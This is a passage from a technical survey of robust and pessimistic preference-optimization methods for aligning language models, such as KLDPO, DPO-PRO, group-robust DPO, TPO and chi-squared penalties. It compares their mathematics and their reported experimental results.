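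(1/η) × [log(π(y₁ | x)/π_t(y₁ | x)) − log(π(y₂ | x)/π_t(y₂ | x))] ≈ r̂(x, y₁) − r̂(x, y₂),

where η is a step size. DRO-REBEL minimizes the worst average squared error over an ambiguity set, which may use Wasserstein distance, KL divergence or chi-squared divergence. Squared error has a theoretical advantage over the DPO loss, which becomes almost flat at large margins. The DPO loss has a curvature of 0.25 at a margin of zero but only 0.007 at a margin of 5, so small errors in the loss can hide large errors in the margin. The curvature of squared error is the same everywhere.

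Sahu and Wells report that DRO-REBEL outperforms earlier robust methods on the emotion and ArmoRM tasks. But DRO-REBEL also trains on new responses, while KLDPO and WDPO use a fixed dataset, so comparing it with ordinary REBEL better shows the effect of robustness.

### Changing only the prompts

Mandal, Sasnauskas and Radanović (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, focus on users who ask different things. They measure how close two distributions are by total variation distance, the share of probability that has to move to turn one into the other. In a batch of eight examples with ρ = 0.25, the adversary can move all the weight from the two examples with the lowest losses to the one with the highest, which then counts for three eighths of the batch instead of one eighth.

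Their version of reward-based training has two robust steps. The first fits a reward model to reweighted preference records, so the adversary still chooses among whole records. In the second, only the prompts change:

maximize over π: minimum over prompt distributions P near the observed one of the average of [r̂(x, y) − β log(π(y | x)/π₀(y | x))],

where the policy itself writes the responses y. Each update samples a batch of prompts, generates responses, gives more weight to the prompts with the worst results, and improves the policy on the weighted batch. Mandal and colleagues also offer a robust version of DPO, which reweights whole records as KLDPO does but by total variation.

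The arbitrary constants in Bradley-Terry rewards create a weakness in the second step. If the reward model scores all medical answers five points below all coding answers, the adversary chooses medical prompts even if the policy already answers them well. Measuring each reward as a gain over the reference policy would remove the problem.

Reweighting prompts also makes a difference only when the policy must do worse on some prompts to do better on others. If a policy could choose the best response to each prompt independently, using accurate rewards, it would be optimal for every distribution of prompts. Real models share weights across prompts and learn from limited data, so the trade-off exists, but its size has to be measured.

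Mandal and colleagues trained models with 2 and 7 billion parameters on the Unified-Feedback dataset and tested them on other datasets, including HHH-Alignment and MT-Bench. Robust training improved the reward models' average accuracy, most clearly in reasoning, and also improved the policies. The test datasets differ from Unified-Feedback in more than their prompts, so the results are better evidence of robustness to a general change of dataset than to prompt shift alone.

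### Changing only the labels

Kim and colleagues argue that an adversary with control over whole records makes training too cautious, because it can emphasize prompts and responses that hardly ever occur. In DPO-PRO, the adversary can change only the share of votes for each response. If q is the observed share for one answer, the adversary may choose any share p for which

(p − q)² / (q(1 − q)) ≤ ρ.

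The left-hand side is the chi-squared divergence between the two shares, without the factor of ½. The worst choice always goes against the policy's current ranking. If the policy favors the answer, it is

p = q − √(ρ q(1 − q)),

or zero if this is negative. DPO-PRO then trains on p instead of q, so it needs no approximation and almost no additional computation.

With ρ = 0.1, the worst-case share for the 70–30 vote is 55.5%, and the margin falls from 0.85 to 0.22. If the observed share is between about 35% and 65%, the adversary can shift it to 50%, so the best margin is zero. For a 90% majority, the margin falls proportionally less, from 2.2 to 1.4.

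DPO-PRO is less conservative than KLDPO because it limits how far the adversary can change each comparison, so the adversary can't ignore most of the dataset and concentrate on a few difficult pairs. But if each pair has a single vote, q is 0 or 1, so no change is allowed and DPO-PRO is identical to DPO. Kim and colleagues suggest replacing such labels with values slightly away from 0 and 1, which treats every pair as equally uncertain.

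The method was tested on UltraFeedback with a small Phi-3 model, and preferences were flipped with a probability of 30% or 60%. The table gives the percentage of the model's responses that a reward model judged better than the dataset's preferred responses.

| Method | No flips | 30% flips | 60% flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 29.8 | 28.2 | 21.8 |
| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.008 | 32.6 | 27.8 | 22.0 |
| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.1 | 27.2 | 27.0 | 24.1 |

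Kim and colleagues write that DPO-PRO was better at every noise level on this measure, but at 30% flips both versions in the table did slightly worse than DPO. Judging by the formula, this is probably because DPO-PRO nearly ignores some real preferences at that noise level. The flips turn a 90% preference into a 66% majority, and with ρ = 0.1 DPO-PRO gives this a margin of only 0.04. At 60% flips, most labels are wrong, so ignoring them is better than learning the wrong ranking from them, as DPO does.

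*Preference Robustness for DPO with Applications to Public Health* (Kim, Verma and colleagues, 2025) applies DPO-PRO to a model that turns health workers' priorities into rules for allocating phone calls to mothers. In one test, DPO-PRO's win rate rose from 35% with no preference labels flipped to 64% with 30% flipped, while DPO's fell from 55% to 45%. Extra noise shouldn't help a method this much, so the comparison probably contains a lot of random variation.

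### Changing the mix of groups

When developers know which group each annotator belongs to, they can limit the adversary to changing the groups' proportions. Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, minimize the loss of whichever group has the highest loss:

minimize over π: maximum over groups g of the average DPO loss on group g's records.

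The method's abbreviation, GRPO, is also the name of an unrelated reinforcement learning algorithm. During training, the method keeps a weight for each group. At each step, it draws a record, multiplies the weight of that record's group by a factor that grows exponentially with the loss, and rescales all the weights. It then updates the policy in proportion to the group's weight. Groups with persistently high losses gradually count for more, and a correction for group size keeps small groups from losing influence.

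The effect of minimizing the worst-group loss depends on whether the prompt identifies the user's group. Suppose the 70 annotators who like long answers form one group and the other 30 form another. If the prompt doesn't identify the group, the worst-group loss is lowest at a margin of zero, regardless of the groups' sizes. Ramesh and colleagues include the group in the prompt, so the policy can give each group the answer it prefers. Developers then also need to know the user's group after deployment.

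The experiment with real opinions used Gemma-2B, a two-billion-parameter model, and survey answers from people in Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan. For each country, the most popular answer counted as preferred over a randomly chosen alternative. On average over five runs, the robust method, here with a squared loss instead of DPO's, improved the worst-off group's loss and accuracy and narrowed the gap between groups. Giving small groups more weight would not have been enough, because the two groups that did worst initially, Egypt (570 questions) and Japan (712), each had more questions than India or China.

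Ramesh and colleagues found that training for the worst group has little advantage when groups are equally large and equally difficult. It can also reduce average performance, so they describe a version that balances worst-group and average performance. The adversary can only mix the known groups, so the method offers no protection for a country missing from the data.

### All three levels

TPO, Jian and Yang's method, combines these ideas. The adversary may change the proportions of groups, the prompts within each group and the preferences for each pair, each within its own radius, but not the recorded responses. In each training round, TPO first searches for a small change to each prompt's internal representation that increases the loss, then gives more weight to the groups with high losses, and finally updates the policy.

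At the preference level, the adversary may flip a share s of each label. The loss of a pair with margin m, now measured in favor of the labeled answer, then becomes

−log σ(m) + s × max(m, 0).

The additional term is simple because flipping a pair's label raises its loss by exactly m. With ordinary DPO, a larger margin always reduces the loss on a pair with one vote, so no finite margin is best. TPO's loss is lowest at a margin of log((1 − s)/s), which is 4.6 for s = 1% and 2.9 for s = 5%. Unlike DPO-PRO, TPO therefore limits overconfidence even when every pair has only one vote. But it applies the same limit to every pair in a group, whether the preference is obvious or doubtful.

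Jian and Yang tested TPO on data with artificial shifts. The table gives the percentage of response pairs that a half-billion-parameter Qwen model ranked correctly.

| Method | No shift | Groups | Prompts | Preferences | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 86.9 | 81.8 | 83.2 | 82.9 | 82.6 |
| WDPO | 84.9 | 82.7 | 85.1 | 84.0 | 84.2 |
| TPO, group level only | 84.9 | 83.0 | 83.5 | 82.3 | 82.1 |
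| TPO, prompt level only | 85.9 | 82.8 | 84.7 | 85.0 | 84.4 |
| TPO, preference level only | 85.6 | 82.8 | 84.3 | 83.3 | 83.2 |
| TPO | 87.0 | 84.6 | 85.5 | 85.4 | 85.3 |

Full TPO scored best in every column, but its separate parts did not reliably help most under the shifts they are meant to address. Under preference shift, the prompt-level part improved on DPO by 2.1 points and the preference-level part by only 0.4. Small changes to the prompts' representations may protect against overfitting whatever the shift. Results also varied by model. With a one-billion-parameter Llama model, WDPO had lower average accuracy than DPO under every shift, although TPO still came first.

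TPO's proven rate is n^(−1/4), where n is the number of records in the smallest group, so dividing the data into many small groups weakens the guarantee.

### Wrong labels and different users

Robustness to noise and robustness to shift are different goals. With noise, some training labels are wrong, and users want what the correct labels indicate. With shift, the labels may all accurately reflect the annotators' preferences, but users have different ones. A high loss on a pair is therefore a reason to suspect its label when the problem is noise, whereas the same pair may be valuable for training when the problem is shift.

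This explains an apparent conflict between KLDPO and Dr. DPO, a method that Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models*. Both use a KL ambiguity set around the recorded pairs, and Wu and colleagues describe theirs as training for the worst case. But the objective inside their maximum is the log-likelihood, which is the loss with a minus sign. Maximizing it selects the distribution on which the policy already does best. The two objectives are

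KLDPO: τ log(average of exp(loss/τ))

Dr. DPO: −β′ log(average of exp(−loss/β′)),

where the first is for a fixed τ, and β′ has the same role in the second. KLDPO's objective lies above the ordinary average loss and Dr. DPO's lies below it.

Wu and colleagues' example has one correctly labeled pair with a loss of 0.1 and one flipped pair with a loss of 1.0. With β′ = 0.1, Dr. DPO weights the first pair by about 2 and the second by about 0. This reduces the average loss from 0.55 to 0.10, although they call it a worst-case distribution. KLDPO with τ = 0.1 would reverse the weights and raise the average loss to 1.0.

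DPO's updates already depend on how badly the policy misranks a pair. The next table shows how the additional weights change the size of an update before rescaling, with τ = β′ = 1. A negative margin means the policy disagrees with the label.

| Margin in favor of the labeled answer | DPO | Dr. DPO | KLDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| −3 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 20.1 |

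Dr. DPO learns most from pairs where the policy barely favors either answer, and nearly ignores pairs where it strongly favors the rejected one. This makes sense if the labels it nearly ignores are usually mistakes. In the 70–30 example, Dr. DPO with β′ = 1 has no finite best margin, so it keeps increasing the long answer's lead, as though the 30 dissenting votes were errors. KLDPO halves the lead, as though those votes might represent future users. The votes alone are not enough to determine which interpretation is right.

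Experiments mostly fit this reading. Wu and colleagues flipped up to 40% of the labels in Anthropic's dialogue data. With 40% flipped, Dr. DPO ranked 58.8% of test pairs correctly and DPO 55.2%. GPT-4 preferred Dr. DPO's answers to the dataset's chosen ones 61.7% of the time, compared with 49.0% for DPO. The size of the second difference is hard to explain, because Dr. DPO's win rate was lower with the original labels, at 56.7%.

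In Kim and colleagues' tests, Dr. DPO did better than both DPO and DPO-PRO when 30% of the labels were flipped, but worse than both when 60% were. The signs predict this reversal, because once most labels are wrong, the correct ones are in the minority and lose their weight. In Jian and Yang's tests of external shift, Dr. DPO had lower average accuracy than DPO in every setting on both models.

For pairs that the policy ranks as labeled, TPO has the same preference-level loss as conservative DPO, an earlier method for noisy labels that assumes a fixed flip rate. In Wu and colleagues' experiments, conservative DPO ranked test pairs about as accurately as DPO, but its answers won less often. Deriving a loss from a worst case can therefore produce an existing correction for label noise, with the same practical limits.

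### Is the loss the right thing to protect?

Most of these methods limit the worst-case loss on recorded pairs of responses. A low loss means that the policy predicts well which response people prefer, but it doesn't directly measure the quality of the responses that the policy writes for users.

The adversary may therefore choose pairs from which the policy can learn nothing. If votes on a pair are evenly split, no policy can reduce the pair's average loss below 0.69. KLDPO still gives such pairs more weight than pairs whose loss can be reduced to 0.3, and worst-group training can focus on a group whose members disagree with each other. Ramesh and colleagues' survey experiment avoids this problem because it counts each country's most popular answer as its only preference. Subtracting the lowest achievable loss from each pair's or group's loss would correct the comparison, but developers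 would have to estimate that minimum.

The other consequence is that the policy may give a high probability to a response outside the dataset and still have a low loss under every distribution in the ambiguity set. This can happen because the adversary only reweights recorded pairs, so it can't add a new response.

The best reply begins with the fact that the loss above the achievable minimum is the average KL divergence between people's actual vote shares and those the policy implies. If this excess is small under every distribution in the set, the implied rewards are nearly right for all of them, including the users' distribution if the set contains it. A DPO policy is exactly optimal for its own implied rewards, so it is then also close to the best policy for those users, provided the data cover the responses it would choose.

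Ramesh and colleagues derive the same group-robust DPO loss from the worst group's value, meaning its average reward minus the KL penalty. The proof works because the group is part of the prompt, so one policy can be optimal for every group. With limited data or a small model, minimizing the worst loss and maximizing the worst value can still lead to different policies.

Mandal and colleagues' policy step addresses the objection more directly because it scores the policy's own responses under the worst-case distribution of prompts. DRO-REBEL also trains on new responses, but its adversary still maximizes a prediction error. Both methods score those responses with a learned reward. If that reward overrates padded answers to every prompt, those answers keep their high scores however the adversary reweights the prompts.

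## Where the two kinds of caution are the same mathematics

An adversary who can change the rewards as well as the prompts can lower the score of an overrated answer. Developers train against such an adversary whenever they penalize distance from the reference policy. Pessimism and distributional robustness also share a formula for combining uncertain scores, and a set of data distributions can serve either purpose, depending on its size. Methods that share this mathematics can still prevent different failures.

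### A penalty on the policy is an adversary on the reward

Take a single prompt and write z(y) for the ratio π(y)/π₀(y). KL and chi-squared divergence are both f-divergences, which average a convex function f of this ratio over the reference policy's responses:

D(π, π₀) = sum of π₀(y) × f(z(y)).

For chi-squared divergence, f(z) = ½(z − 1)². For KL divergence, we can use f(z) = z log z − z + 1, because the last two terms cancel in the sum.

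A convex curve never falls below its tangent lines. For a line with slope s, this means

f(z) ≥ s × z − f\*(s),

where f\*(s), the convex conjugate of f, is the largest value that s × z − f(z) can take. The two sides are equal where the curve itself has slope s. Now let an adversary lower the reward of each response by d(y). Setting s = d(y)/β, multiplying by β × π₀(y) and summing over responses gives

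β × D(π, π₀) ≥ sum of π(y) × d(y) − β × sum of π₀(y) × f\*(d(y)/β),

with equality when d(y) = β × f′(z(y)). The penalized objective is therefore the result of a contest:

average of r̂ − β × D(π, π₀) = minimum over d of [average of (r̂ − d) + β × sum of π₀(y) × f\*(d(y)/β)],

where the averages run over the policy's own responses. The adversary lowers rewards and pays a cost that depends on the reference policy.

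For chi-squared divergence, the worst reduction is d = β(z − 1), and the penalty is the sum of π₀(y) × [d(y) + d(y)²/(2β)]. The term π₀(y) × d(y) cancels the benefit of lowering every reward equally, so only differences between responses matter. The squared term is also weighted by π₀(y), so lowering the reward of a rare response adds little to the penalty. Lowering a reward by one point adds 1/500 as much at a reference probability of 0.1% as at 50%.

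Suppose β = 0.1 and training raises a response's probability from 1% to 50%. A negative number in the table means the adversary raises the reward.

| Response | Reference policy | Trained policy | Reduction under KL | Reduction under chi-squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 99% | 50% | −0.07 | −0.05 |
| Rare | 1% | 50% | 0.39 | 4.90 |

*Regularized Policies are Reward Robust* (Husain, Ciosek and Tomioka, 2021) proves a general version of this equivalence for reinforcement learning. It also shows that the best policy with the penalty is optimal for the adversary's rewards without the penalty.

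In *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022) derive the worst-case reward reductions for KL divergence and for a family of divergences that includes chi-squared. At the optimum, the adversary gives all the responses that the policy uses the same score. In the riddle example with β = 0.5, training raised the probability of the sponge answer from 20% to 65%. The adversary lowers the sponge's score from 1 to 0.41 and raises the pipe's from 0 to 0.41. The amount it subtracts from each score is β log(π/π₀), which is also DPO's implied reward, up to a constant that depends on the prompt.

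### Which mistakes the penalty covers

The equality holds for any convex penalty, so a penalty isn't adequate just because it corresponds to an adversary. Whether it is adequate depends on how heavily the adversary would be penalized for reproducing the reward model's actual mistakes.

If the true reward is r, then r̂ − r is one of the reductions the adversary could have chosen. The true value is therefore at least the penalized objective minus the cost of that choice. For chi-squared divergence, with values measured as gains over the reference policy, this gives

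true gain ≥ learned gain − β × χ²(π, π₀) − ε²/(2β),

where ε is the reward model's root-mean-square error over the reference policy's responses. The last term has the same form as the overoptimization term in Huang and colleagues' guarantee for χPO. It is the adversary's bill for the reward model's errors. Since the reference policy has a penalized gain of zero, the best penalized policy has at least that, and its true gain can't be lower than −ε²/(2β).

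Suppose a reward model overrates by one point a response that the reference policy produces 1% of the time, and scores every other response correctly. With β = 0.1, a chi-squared penalty guarantees that the trained policy is at most 0.05 points worse than the reference policy. A KL penalty guarantees only 0.53, because the penalty on the KL adversary grows exponentially with the amount by which it reduces the reward.

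If the response's true reward is half a point lower than the alternative's but the model scores it half a point higher, training with the KL penalty raises the response's probability to 60% and lowers the policy's true reward by 0.30. With the chi-squared penalty, the probability rises to only 6% and the policy's true reward falls by 0.02.

When errors are much smaller than β, the two adversaries' costs are nearly the same, because exp(d/β) − 1 is close to d/β + d²/(2β²). The choice between the penalties matters most for large errors on rare responses. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) makes a similar prediction for rewards that are occasionally extreme. It also studies another penalty, based on Rényi divergence, by deliberately adding such extremes to the reward.

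The inequality doesn't depend on why the learned reward is wrong, so it still holds if r is the users' reward and differs from the annotators'. A policy penalty therefore also limits the harm from preference shift, but the limit is weak when people disagree about common responses. In the earlier example with equally common long and short answers, reversing a one-point preference gives ε² = 1. With β = 0.5, the guarantee then allows a loss of a full point. The argument also assumes fixed prompts, so it doesn't cover prompt shift.

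A stronger penalty protects against more reward errors but lowers the guaranteed value, which is the penalized objective. Brekelmans and colleagues illustrate this with a small grid in which an agent gains 5 points for reaching a goal and loses 1 for stepping into water. Near the goal, the adversary lowers the reward for moving toward it and raises the reward for moving toward the water. A stronger penalty lets the policy withstand larger changes of this kind.

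### A robust DPO that is pessimistic

Developers can also start with the set of plausible rewards and derive the penalty from it. *Twice Regularized Markov Decision Processes* (2023) does this for reinforcement learning, with a penalty that depends on the chosen set. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization for Offline Learning* (Ahmed, Wang and Wang, 2026) applies the same idea to preference data.

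They assume that each response's true reward lies within a margin κ(y) of its estimate. Whatever the policy does, the worst reward is then r̂(y) − κ(y), and the best policy is proportional to

π₀(y) × exp((r̂(y) − κ(y))/β).

This is the solution of the standard objective with each probability multiplied by exp(−κ(y)/β) and then rescaled. In principle, developers could therefore adjust a trained DPO model without retraining it. With β = 0.1, if one response's margin is 0.1 wider than another's, its probability relative to the other falls by a factor of about 2.7.

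The margins come from a graph in which responses are points and the number of comparisons between two responses is the strength of their link. If annotators compared A with B 100 times and B with C four times, the margin for C is nearly twice the margin for A or B. Indirect comparisons count too, so the data provide some evidence about A against C even though nobody compared them directly.

Ten times as many comparisons of each kind would make every margin about 3.2 times narrower. The set therefore describes sampling error, and the method is pessimistic despite its name. Ahmed and colleagues themselves describe the method as an application of pessimism. The name is also ambiguous, because Xu and colleagues cite an earlier "provably robust DPO" that corrects for randomly flipped labels.

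The experiments are small. In a grid world, the method's return was 0.609, compared with 0.570 for DPO, and it violated 73% fewer constraints. But the researchers also doubled the environment's randomness, a change that margins based on comparison counts don't describe.

One test with a half-billion-parameter Qwen model replaced the margins with a score for how ambiguous a prompt is. The model ranked 58% of pairs correctly both before and after the adjustment. If such a score is the same for every response to a prompt, it cancels when the probabilities are rescaled, so this test provides little evidence about the theory.

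### One formula for uncertain rewards

An interval treats every reward inside it as equally possible for the adversary. Hahami and colleagues instead start with a probability distribution p over the rewards that a response might have, such as the scores from an ensemble. The adversary can replace p with another distribution Q, at a cost:

robust reward = minimum over Q of [average of r under Q + β × KL(Q, p)] = −β log(average of exp(−r/β) under p).

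To get the worst Q, the adversary multiplies the probability of each score r by exp(−r/β) and rescales. This is the solution of the standard training objective with the sign of r reversed, so the adversary shifts probability toward low scores, whereas the policy shifts it toward responses with high scores.

Suppose eight of ten reward models score a response 1 and two score it 0, so the mean is 0.8. The last column shows the variance rule, mean − variance/(2β), which we get by expanding the formula and dropping every term after the variance.

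| β | Adversary's weight on the two low scores | Robust reward | Variance rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 22% | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 40% | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| 0.1 | over 99.9% | 0.16 | −0.09 |
| 0.01 | over 99.9% | 0.02 | −8.09 |

A large β heavily penalizes changes to the distribution, so the robust reward approaches the mean. As β approaches zero, the robust reward approaches the minimum. At β = 0.1, it exceeds the minimum by almost exactly β log 5, because one model in five gives the lowest score.

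The variance rule is exact if the possible rewards are normally distributed. Here it fails at β = 0.1, where it gives −0.09 although no model scored the response below 0. No reweighting of the ten scores can produce an average below the lowest one, so the adversary could not reach this value. The table uses the sample variance, which divides by nine instead of ten. Dividing by ten would give exactly 0 at β = 0.1, but a smaller β would still give a value below 0.

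Hahami and colleagues nonetheless recommend the variance rule for small ensembles. With five models, even the estimated variance has a relative error of about 71%, and estimates of the later terms in the expansion are worse. With the exact formula, a single low score can determine the result when β is small.

They also use the same β for the adversary and for the KL penalty on the policy, though they note that the two have different roles. This can give extreme results. Coste and colleagues used a KL weight of 0.01 in their PPO runs, and using that value for the adversary too would mean subtracting 50 times the variance. Five scores between 0.6 and 0.8, like those of response A in the earlier ensemble example, would give a reward of 0.50, even though the models nearly agree. Developers could tune the two values of β separately, or use the minimum score whenever the variance rule gives a lower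 reward.

The formula doesn't determine whether uncertainty should lower a reward. Hahami and colleagues also use a Bayesian argument to derive β log(average of exp(r/β)), which reverses the sign of β and raises the reward of uncertain responses. For the ten models with β = 0.1, it gives 0.98 instead of 0.16. KLDPO and Dr. DPO differ by the same change of sign, applied to losses on recorded pairs instead of reward model scores.

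The shared mathematics also doesn't determine which failure the adversary represents. If the ten scores come from models trained on the same kind of data, their disagreement is partly due to a lack of evidence, and more comparisons should reduce it. If they come from ten groups of users, the disagreement reflects differences in taste, and the same calculation guards against a change in the mix of users.

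But applying the formula to each response separately is too cautious for groups. Suppose one group gives answer A a score of 1 and answer B a score of 0, while another group does the reverse. The minimum is 0 for both answers, yet a policy that gives each answer half the time earns 0.5 from both groups. If the adversary has to choose one group for the whole policy, this policy's worst-case score is 0.5, whereas the per-response formula gives it 0.

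### What the radius means

With a set of data distributions, the purpose depends on what happens to the radius as the dataset grows. Duchi and Namkoong (2016), in *Variance-based regularization with convex objectives*, use a chi-squared radius of ρ/n around n observed records. The adversary starts with a weight of 1/n on each record and moves weight toward those with high losses. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the worst average loss is

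average loss + √(2ρ/n) × s,

where s is the standard deviation of the losses. This is exact unless the adversary would need to give some record a negative weight, in which case the worst loss is lower.

For rewards, the adversary subtracts the same amount. With ρ = 2, this is 2s/√n, or two standard errors. As long as no weight would become negative, a robust learner with a radius of 2/n therefore makes the same reductions as the pessimistic learner described earlier and serves the same purpose.

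Duchi and Namkoong prove that the true loss of the policy or model they select is at most its robust loss plus a term proportional to ρ/n, with a probability that grows with ρ. *Finite-Sample Guarantees for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2020) proves a similar bound for Wasserstein ambiguity sets whose radius shrinks roughly as 1/√n. In both cases, the ambiguity set acts as a confidence set for the distribution that produced the data.

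A fixed radius has a different purpose. Duchi and Namkoong (2018), in *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, keep the radius constant to prepare for a lasting change in the data, and they state that the choice depends on this goal. If the losses have a standard deviation of 0.5, the adversary adds the following amounts to the average loss:

| Records | Radius of 2/n | Fixed radius of 0.02 |
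|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001 | 0.10 |

As the dataset grows, a confidence set soon becomes too small to include users whose prompts differ from the training prompts. In an earlier example, 20% of training prompts were about medicine, compared with half of users' prompts. The chi-squared divergence between the two mixtures is 0.28. A radius of 2/n falls below that once the dataset has more than seven records.

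The number of records therefore can't determine a fixed radius. Duchi and Namkoong call how to choose the radius an open question. They suggest splitting the data into deliberately dissimilar validation sets, for example by label or loss, to see which radius works across them. This helps only if future changes resemble differences already in the data.

Preparing for large changes can also slow learning. If the divergence grows like the kth power of the probability ratio, the error in the worst-case loss with n records shrinks roughly as n^(−1/2) for k = 2 but only as n^(−1/3) for k = 1.5. A lower k allows more extreme reweighting, so the result depends more on a few records with very high losses.

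### The radius in WDPO

Xu and colleagues want to protect against preference shift, which calls for a fixed radius. Their convergence theorem for WDPO fits this aim because it covers the exact worst case at a fixed radius. But their practical algorithm replaces the worst case with a penalty on the derivative of the loss. They justify this replacement with a result from *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization and Variation Regularization* (2017), which they apply with a radius that shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. Their experiments use constants of 0.005 and 0.01.

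This doesn't make the experiments wrong, because with a single dataset any radius can be written as a constant divided by √n. For example, 0.01 is 1/√10,000. The approximation needs a small radius, however it was chosen. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Estimation in High Dimensions* (2022) describes the worst case and the penalty as equivalent in the limit as the radius approaches zero. If the loss is smooth enough, doubling the radius doubles the penalty but quadruples the possible error in the approximation.

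The justification is therefore strongest for small changes, such as those caused by sampling error, and weakest for the large ones that a preference shift may involve. The practical penalty is also based on small changes to the numbers that represent tokens, and these don't turn a vote for a long answer into a vote for a short one. WDPO may still help when preferences change by making the policy less sensitive to details of the training data, but its theory doesn't show that it trains for the worst case over users' preferences.

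### Chi-squared between policies and between votes

Two methods can use the same divergence for different purposes. χPO uses chi-squared divergence to compare policies, so a large value means that training has made rare responses common. DPO-PRO uses it to compare the observed share of votes with the adversary's, where a large value means that many people have changed their votes.

χPO and DPO-PRO can treat the same response differently. If a response has a reference probability of 0.1% and wins every vote, χPO strongly penalizes a policy that gives it often, whereas DPO-PRO makes no correction. If a common response wins 60% of votes, χPO penalizes a policy only slightly for favoring it, but DPO-PRO with ρ = 0.1 treats the comparison as a tie.

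The radius argument also applies to votes. Suppose 70% of N votes favor an answer. Setting DPO-PRO's radius to 4/N would lower that share by two standard errors, to 60.8% with 100 votes and 69.1% with 10,000. DPO-PRO would then be a pessimistic method that guards against having too few votes. With the fixed radius of 0.1 that Kim and colleagues tested, the worst-case share is 55.5% however many people vote. That makes sense only if future users' preferences may actually differ from the voters'.

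## Cases in which only one kind of caution helps

Whether one kind of caution can replace the other depends on what its adversary can change. Two small cases show the limits. In the first, the data have no evidence about some responses, but users want exactly what the annotators wanted. In the second, the data are unlimited, but users want something different.

### Missing responses, same users

Huang and colleagues give an example with four responses, two common and two rare. An unlucky dataset contains only the common ones, and the learner must choose between two candidate rewards. One reward rates the first rare response as excellent and the second as worthless, and the other reverses these ratings.

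Suppose the learner uses KLDPO, which gives more weight to recorded pairs with a high loss. Both candidates score the common responses identically, so they have the same loss on every recorded pair. Whatever weights the adversary chooses,

weighted loss of the first candidate = weighted loss of the second candidate.

Their worst cases are therefore equal too, so KLDPO may pick the wrong candidate. Measuring closeness by total variation or reweighting whole groups gives the same tie. Changing the labels, as DPO-PRO does, also gives the same tie, because candidates with equal margins have equal losses under either label.

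A wider choice of policies doesn't help, because the DPO loss depends only on the relative odds of the two responses in a pair. If the votes match the half-point difference between the common responses, DPO with β = 0.1 fits odds of 186 to 1 in favor of the decent one. The loss is the same whether a policy with these odds gives the two common responses 99% of its probability or 1%. KLDPO with τ = 1 reduces the odds to 15 to 1, but it doesn't control where the rest of the probability goes either.

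χPO's loss also uses only the recorded pairs. Its protection comes from the way it converts rewards into probabilities. With β = 0.1, a reward between 0 and 1 can raise a response's probability at most 11-fold, even if the learner picks the wrong candidate. Huang and colleagues' theorem therefore also assumes a limit on the reward difference that any available policy implies between any two responses, recorded or not. They note that developers can measure this difference and control it by clipping.

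KLDPO still fails if the worthless rare response appears in the data once and wins by luck. It can change how much this pair counts, but it can't supply the missing votes against the response. Without those votes, both DPO and KLDPO can always reduce the loss by favoring the response more.

### Can an adversary that moves data help?

The divergence KLDPO uses prevents its adversary from adding records. *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance* (2016) points out that Burg entropy, which is KL divergence with its two arguments swapped, has the opposite problem. With a radius of 0.1, it lets the adversary move 9.5% of the probability to any records, however implausible. The Wasserstein distance lies between these extremes because moving probability farther uses up more of the radius. In its simplest version, a radius of 0.1 lets the adversary move a tenth of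 the records by one unit or a hundredth of them by ten units.

Suppose the Wasserstein radius is large enough for an adversary to turn some records into comparisons that involve the rare responses. The worst comparison for either candidate is one in which a response with a score of 0 beats one with a score of 1. Its loss is 1.31 for both candidates, so they remain tied if the adversary has to move the records the same distance in each case.

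The result changes if the learner can also choose the average of the two candidates, the same compromise that DPO with a supervised term needs. The learner prefers this average because its largest reward difference is only half a point, so its worst comparison has a loss of 0.97. Moving data can therefore help with missing evidence, but only if the radius is large enough and such a compromise is available.

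Blanchet, Li and colleagues (2024) explain in *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics* that for linear models, if the adversary can move inputs but not change labels, robust training adds a penalty exactly equal to the radius times the size of the model's weights. In a linear version of DPO, these weights describe the change from the reference policy. If the data never vary in some direction, a nonzero weight in that direction raises the penalty without improving the fit, so the best weight is zero.

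In the four-response example with a separate feature for each response, both rare responses then get an implied reward halfway between those of the two common responses. If the radius is small enough to leave the difference between the common responses nearly unchanged, the decent response gets about 98% of the probability and the policy's true value is about 0.50. But this result is partly due to the linear model, because ordinary DPO, trained in small steps from the reference policy, would also leave the unused weights at zero.

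The protection is weaker when responses share features. If a padded answer has the same features as a good recorded answer, but at twice the strength, a linear model gives it twice the implied reward. The penalty shrinks both rewards, but the padded answer's reward is still higher.

The practical WDPO algorithm is even weaker because it measures how steeply the loss changes only at the recorded pairs. Two neural networks can have the same losses and slopes at those pairs yet give very different scores to a response far from the data. WDPO may discourage sudden jumps near recorded responses, but it doesn't reliably detect missing evidence elsewhere.

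### Full data, different users

Suppose a prompt has two responses, each with 50% probability under the reference policy. In training, 90% of people prefer the first response, but after deployment only 30% do.

With unlimited comparisons, the learned reward difference is exactly log 9, or about 2.2 points. With β = 0.5, DPO gives the first response 98.8% of the time and χPO gives it 93.4% of the time. χPO's slightly lower figure comes from its stronger penalty, not from any detected risk. The coverage coefficient can't exceed 2 with two equally common responses, so the chi-squared penalty is at most 0.25 points. Ensembles don't help either, since all the members would learn the same 2.2-point difference.

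Even χPO's small hedge shrinks toward zero with more data if developers reduce β in proportion to 1/√n, as the theory prescribes. Four times as many comparisons would halve β to 0.25, and χPO would then give the first response 99.9% of the time. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) describes pessimism as encouraging a learner to stay within the current data distribution. That doesn't help here, because the data cover both responses well.

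A label adversary can represent the change, but it needs a very large radius. For DPO-PRO to allow a shift from 90% to 30%, its radius must be

(0.9 − 0.3)² / (0.9 × 0.1) = 4,

which is 40 times the larger of the two radii that Kim and colleagues tested on UltraFeedback. The range of possible vote shares then includes 50%, so the best margin is zero and the policy stays at the reference.

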